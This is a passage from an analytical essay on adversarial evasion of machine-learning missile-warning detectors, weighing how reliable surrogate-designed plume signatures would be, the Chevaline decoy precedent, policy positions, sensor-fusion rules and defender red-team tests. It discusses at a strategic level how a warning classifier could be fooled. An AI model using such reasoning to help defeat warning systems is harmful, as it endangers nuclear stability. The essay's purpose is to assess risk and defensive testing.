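|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 62% |
| Partly shared | 48% | 80% |
| Fully shared | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, there is an 80 percent chance that the detector has the weakness, in which case each missile escapes 99 percent of the time. Otherwise each escapes 54 percent of the time. In the last row, either all the missiles escape or none do.

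The right-hand column matters because Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly on the ground that it showed only five missiles. An attacker that expected officers to dismiss a few detections would not need every missile to evade detection. But it would be relying on the judgment of an officer it knew nothing about, probably during a crisis, and radar reports would follow within minutes.

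Linked outcomes also mean that evasion can fail for every missile at once. In the last row, the defender has a 10 percent chance of seeing all 50. Linked outcomes also do not make the evasion work in the first place. The 90 percent chance of evasion applies only if the four conditions hold. If the chance of that is 14 percent, the overall chance of evasion is only about 13 percent, even in the last row.

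### How sure would an attacker have to be?

The minimum success rate depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from a successful attack and L the loss from a failed one, both compared with not attacking, and let p be the chance of success. Attacking pays on average only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means:

p > L / (G + L)

If failure is 19 times as bad as success is good, the attacker needs at least a 95 percent chance of success. An attacker with a 14 percent chance would gain on average only if failure were less than about a sixth as bad as success was good.

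For a nuclear attack, L is very large. McDonnell and colleagues point out that a failed attack shows the victim that its opponent wants to deal a devastating blow but cannot. The victim then has a strong incentive to use its own nuclear forces to disarm the attacker before the attacker can try again.

Even successful evasion would gain the attacker less than it might seem, because submarines at sea could still retaliate. In *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley list the targets of a surprise first strike as land-based missiles, bombers on the ground and command posts that the attacker can locate. Warning gives the defender a chance to use or move those forces before the warheads arrive, but it makes much less difference to submarines at sea.

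Leaders who expect to be attacked anyway would accept a lower chance that the evasion works. McDonnell and colleagues describe a rapidly escalating conventional war in which leaders come to believe that striking first is far better than absorbing a full attack. If that belief reduced L from 19 times G to equal to G, the required chance would fall from 95 to 50 percent. Evasion of doubtful quality is therefore most dangerous in a severe crisis.

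### What agreement among surrogates can show

An adversary could build many surrogates and test an altered signature on all of them. If it fooled every one, that would be evidence that the evasion would transfer, particularly if the surrogates used different simulation codes, network designs and assumptions about the missile. But that evidence would apply only to detectors like those surrogates.

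If the signature fools 100 surrogates out of 100, a standard statistical rule gives the adversary 95 percent confidence that it would fool at least 97 percent of detectors built the same way. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the defender's detector was built that way, and that the signature would fool any other kind of detector only 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 54 percent. Fooling 10,000 surrogates out of 10,000 would raise it only to 55 percent.

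The rest of the uncertainty comes from the adversary's guesses about the defender's labels, background recordings and estimates of the missile, which all the surrogates share. The adversary can vary those guesses, but only within a range it thinks plausible, and the truth may lie outside that range. In the dispute over glider heat, two outside estimates agreed closely, but a later calculation was several times lower.

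Surrogates are more useful for ruling out an evasion than for confirming one. If a signature fails against several of the adversary's own surrogates, even if it evades others, the adversary has good reason to expect that it could fail against the real detector too.

### Chevaline and the defenses around Moscow

Britain once spent heavily on defeating a defense that it could not test against. In the early 1970s, its nuclear force consisted of four submarines with American-made Polaris missiles, and the government expected to have two at sea in wartime. British governments wanted to be able to destroy Moscow without American help, but the Soviet Union had surrounded the city with radars and nuclear-armed interceptors. Britain responded with Chevaline, a program that replaced one of each missile's three warheads with decoys.

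*The Bomber Will Not Always Get Through* (2025), a post on the British defense blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes declassified Ministry of Defence files on how planners judged their chances. The post's commentary contains some small errors, but the quotations show what the planners had to assume.

One input came from Anatoly Fedoseyev, a leading Soviet designer of electronic valves who defected at the Paris Air Show in 1971. Defence intelligence told the chiefs of staff that he had been a considerable help in estimating the performance of one of the Moscow radars. Another input was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which capped the number of interceptors the planners had to consider.

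They had no Soviet evidence for part of the calculation, which estimated how Chevaline would do if Moscow added interceptors that worked inside the atmosphere. The Soviet Union showed no signs of deploying such interceptors, so they gave the hypothetical missiles "the capability of the corresponding US system". The table shows a 1975 paper's estimates of how many warheads would get through.

| Assumed defense of Moscow | One submarine | Two submarines |
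|---|---|---|
| 64 interceptors above the atmosphere | 12 | 39 |
| 100 interceptors above the atmosphere | 1 | 34 |
| 64 above the atmosphere and 36 inside it | 0 | 17 |

Without Chevaline, the paper expected no Polaris warheads to get through in any of these cases.

The planners based their confidence in Chevaline on calculations against several assumed defenses, including some better than the real one. With two submarines, some warheads got through in every case. With one, the expected number fell from 12 to 1 when the planners added 36 interceptors, so underestimating the defense by that many would have been enough to ruin a one-submarine attack. The quoted figures are expected values without ranges, and nobody knows whether they were right because Britain never used Chevaline in war.

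Allies with good access to each other's analysis could still disagree. In March 1992, British and American officials compared estimates of how Trident, the successor to Polaris, would do against Moscow's defenses. According to the British record, the Americans were more optimistic about how far Soviet defenses could improve before Trident's performance suffered. It also includes a complaint that on some points the Americans preferred to rely on Russian technological inferiority rather than on treaty limits.

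Chevaline is a good precedent for a state designing against an assumed defense, but its problem was easier than evading a warning detector.

The decoys imitated the physical characteristics of a real warhead. They were meant to confuse any radar that measured those characteristics, and did not depend on a quirk in Soviet software. British engineers could also fly them on test rockets to check that they behaved as intended, but could not see how a Soviet radar would classify them.

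An attack on a defended city can also succeed even if most of the warheads are stopped. The 1992 assessment of Trident considered a case in which two submarines launch 384 re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads or dummies through the atmosphere. Against 350 to 400 interceptors, 40 to 45 of them, or about 11 percent, would get through, including enough live warheads to do the required damage. To evade a warning system, nearly the whole salvo must go undetected, because a defender that detected even 11 percent of a large salvo would know that an attack was under way.

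### What policy analysts recommend

Analysts disagree less about whether learned models have weaknesses than about what governments should do about them.

Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae (2019) take the most restrictive position. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, they argue that adversarial examples are a new kind of vulnerability with no robust solution. They recommend keeping machine learning out of nuclear command and out of the intelligence and surveillance systems that support it. They would treat surveillance systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces as nuclear.

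They also want governments to monitor for intrusions, develop the ability to trace attacks and agree not to conduct cyber operations against one another's nuclear systems. These measures would do little against a surrogate, because an adversary that trains a model on its own computers doesn't access anything that belongs to the defender, which leaves no intrusion to detect or trace. Keeping learned models out of the warning chain would deal with the problem directly, but it would also give up whatever the models add to warning.

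Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, expect states to use AI in nuclear command and control and focus on managing the risks. Their study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, drew on workshops and a tabletop exercise in which participants advised the leader of a fictional country. The study lists model evasion among the vulnerabilities AI would bring and recommends more testing, better explanations of how models reach their answers, and measures to build trust between states, such as shared testing standards, crisis hotlines and agreed limits on AI in some systems.

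In a report for CNA, a research organization that works mainly for the US government, McDonnell and colleagues conclude that AI could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on the details. It could lower risk, for example, by giving leaders more time to decide. They recommend specific safeguards for nuclear uses, broader ones for military AI, and basic research on why AI systems fail. Their main example of an attack on an AI system is tampering with its training data, which requires access that the builder of a surrogate does not have.

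These positions date from 2019 and 2023, and American practice has since moved away from the most restrictive one, Avin and Amadae's advice against using machine learning or outside contractors in nuclear surveillance. In 2025 the Space Force accepted missile-warning software that its contractor advertises as using AI throughout, and in 2026 the head of Strategic Command described AI as part of the modernization of the nuclear command network. If those descriptions are accurate, the practical questions in the United States are now how to test learned components and how much weight to give them.

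### Independent sensors and human judgment

Evading one classifier may not matter, mainly because the United States wants evidence from sensors that rely on different physics before it treats a strategic attack as certain. Nuño and Standley's examples include sensors on GPS satellites that detect the flash, radiation and electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Changing a missile's plume would not hide any of these, but the evidence would arrive only after the first detonation.

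McDonnell and colleagues estimate that leaders would have roughly 30 minutes to choose and carry out a response to intercontinental missiles before the warheads began to arrive. An adversary that evaded only the satellites would take away part of that time, because radar would still report the missiles before the warheads arrived.

How much protection a second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the sensors' reports. Nuño and Standley describe a problem with nuclear-detonation sensors that insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". If ground software waits for several sensors to agree before it reports an event, each additional sensor required lowers the chance of a report. The same logic applies to missile warning. In a hypothetical example, a satellite and a radar each detect 90 percent of attacks, until an altered signature reduces the satellite's rate to 10 percent.

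| Rule for reporting an attack | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 91% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 9% |

If the system accepts a report from either sensor, the evasion achieves almost nothing. If it needs both reports, the evasion disables the whole system even though the radar still works. But accepting either report causes more false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, a system that accepts either report gives one about 2 percent of the time, and a system that needs both gives one only 0.01 percent of the time. A defender that requires agreement to avoid starting a war by mistake is therefore more exposed to evasion of a single sensor. Real systems can use both rules, since one report could be enough to alert commanders while a decision to retaliate waits for two.

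Software that merges data can also make satellite and radar warnings less independent of each other. Wehsener and colleagues warn that analysts and policymakers often see only the combined output of several sources, without knowing which data produced it. If one learned model took in both satellite and radar data, it could learn to rely mainly on the satellite data, and a signature that fooled it might then suppress the combined report. A defender can avoid this by keeping separate channels that do not pass through the same model.

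Human judgment limits evasion when people look at the data themselves, because they can still see a bright plume that a classifier labels harmless. In the tabletop exercise, participants trusted human sources more than machines, which suggests that officers might not take the lack of an alert from a classifier as proof that nothing had happened. But the exercise used imaginary countries and systems, and the researchers also discuss the opposite risk, that people come to trust machines too much.

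People also explain away warnings they do not expect. Nuño and Standley describe the two American radar operators who saw a formation of more than 50 aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in December 1941. One of them checked the equipment and found no fault, but headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley think today's operators could make a similar mistake, because many do not believe a surprise nuclear attack is plausible. Similar doubt helped in 1983, when the warning was false. But an evasion that left only a weak or ambiguous warning could do more damage than its effect on the classifier suggests, because operators might dismiss the warning.

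### When a false belief is enough

Evasion can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because governments act on what they believe. McDonnell and colleagues argue that AI makes military power harder to judge, since outsiders can count tanks but cannot easily see how well software performs. Leaders might attack because they wrongly believe they have an advantage.

Surrogate-based evasion could encourage that mistake. An attack designed on a surrogate nearly always fools that surrogate, so a program's own tests would look successful. In the 2026 image benchmark, one basic method fooled its own surrogate almost every time but rarely fooled a vision transformer. A leader who heard only the surrogate result would have no reason to hesitate. Secrecy would make the error harder to catch, because the program could not invite outside critics like those who corrected the estimates of glider heat. It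 also could not announce its success without prompting the defender to change its detector.

Fear of evasion could also lead the defender to make mistakes. Avin and Amadae write that uncertainty about hidden flaws in nuclear systems can lead to reckless confidence or to an exaggerated sense of vulnerability that encourages a state to strike first. They are writing about cyberattacks, but a defender that feared its warning system was blind might react in the same way. It could lower the cutoff for an alarm, accept weaker evidence or let lower-level commanders launch without orders from the top. Each step would reduce the danger of a missed attack but increase the danger of a mistaken or unauthorized launch, even if no adversary had ever built a surrogate.

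Governments worry about capabilities that do not yet exist. British officials who met their American counterparts in 1992 feared that a future missile-defense system, developed in cooperation with Russia, would make Trident useless before the first submarine entered service. *The Indispensable Link*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences essay on strategic defenses, similarly argues that adversaries today worry more about the lack of limits on future missile defenses than about what current systems can do, and that they respond by investing in ways to get through.

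The British case also offers some reassurance. According to Thin Pinstriped Line, Britain believed for at least ten years that its submarines could not carry out their main mission against Moscow alone. Officials told ministers that if Britain stopped improving Polaris, Soviet analysts could work out that it would not get through. The weakness did not lead to an attack. But Britain was also allied with the United States, which had a much larger arsenal, so the case shows little about how a state that relied only on its own forces would behave.

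A former senior US official who took part in Wehsener and colleagues' project said that uncertainty reduces stability, but the effect depends on who is uncertain. An attacker that doubts its evasion will work has a reason to wait, whereas doubts about its warning system give a defender a reason to react sooner. The best outcome for stability is for the defender to know how well its detector resists evasion designed on surrogates without the adversary knowing.

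### What a defender can measure

The defender owns the detector, so it can run the experiment that the adversary can't. It could hire an outside team with no access to classified data to build a surrogate from public sources and commercial software. The team would design altered signatures on its surrogate and hand them over before seeing any results. Cleared staff would then run those signatures through the real detector and record how many it missed. This would measure the weakness of a particular system, whereas the earlier proposal for a test on public vehicle images would measure the general effect of a shared simulator.

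The result would mean little without comparisons. The defender should also try random changes of the same size, to see how often the detector fails when the changes aren't designed to fool it. A second team, with full knowledge of the detector, could find the worst case. Avin and Amadae recommend that people with access to classified information look for weaknesses of this kind, but such a team would know far more than an adversary. If the insiders succeeded often and the outsiders rarely did, secrecy would be protecting a weak detector, and that protection could vanish if the design leaked.

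The team should count only misses on signatures that a real missile could produce. The defender should also check the rest of the warning chain, because a missed classification matters much less if radar operators or analysts catch the launch. Nuño and Standley propose a standing team of mock adversaries to surprise operators with unplanned exercises. These could include launches that the classifier has labeled harmless.

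If the outside team's signatures regularly evaded the detector, the defender would know it had a problem, since a state with more money and better rocket data could probably do at least as well. If none of 300 signatures evaded it, the defender could be 95 percent confident that the team's true success rate was below about 1 percent, but that figure would apply only to that team's methods. Testing with several independent teams would give a better idea of the range of success rates, and the defender would need to repeat the test whenever it retrained the detector or installed new software.

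The defender would have to keep the signatures that evaded its detector as secret as the detector itself, probably even from the outside team. It could still announce that it runs such tests and changes its detector in response. An adversary would then know that any weakness it had found with its surrogate might already be fixed.

Wehsener and colleagues found that groups that attack AI systems to improve them are "too few and far between", and they recommend a trusted community where such groups could share what they learn. For missile warning, that community would have to include both people who know the detectors and people who have never seen them.
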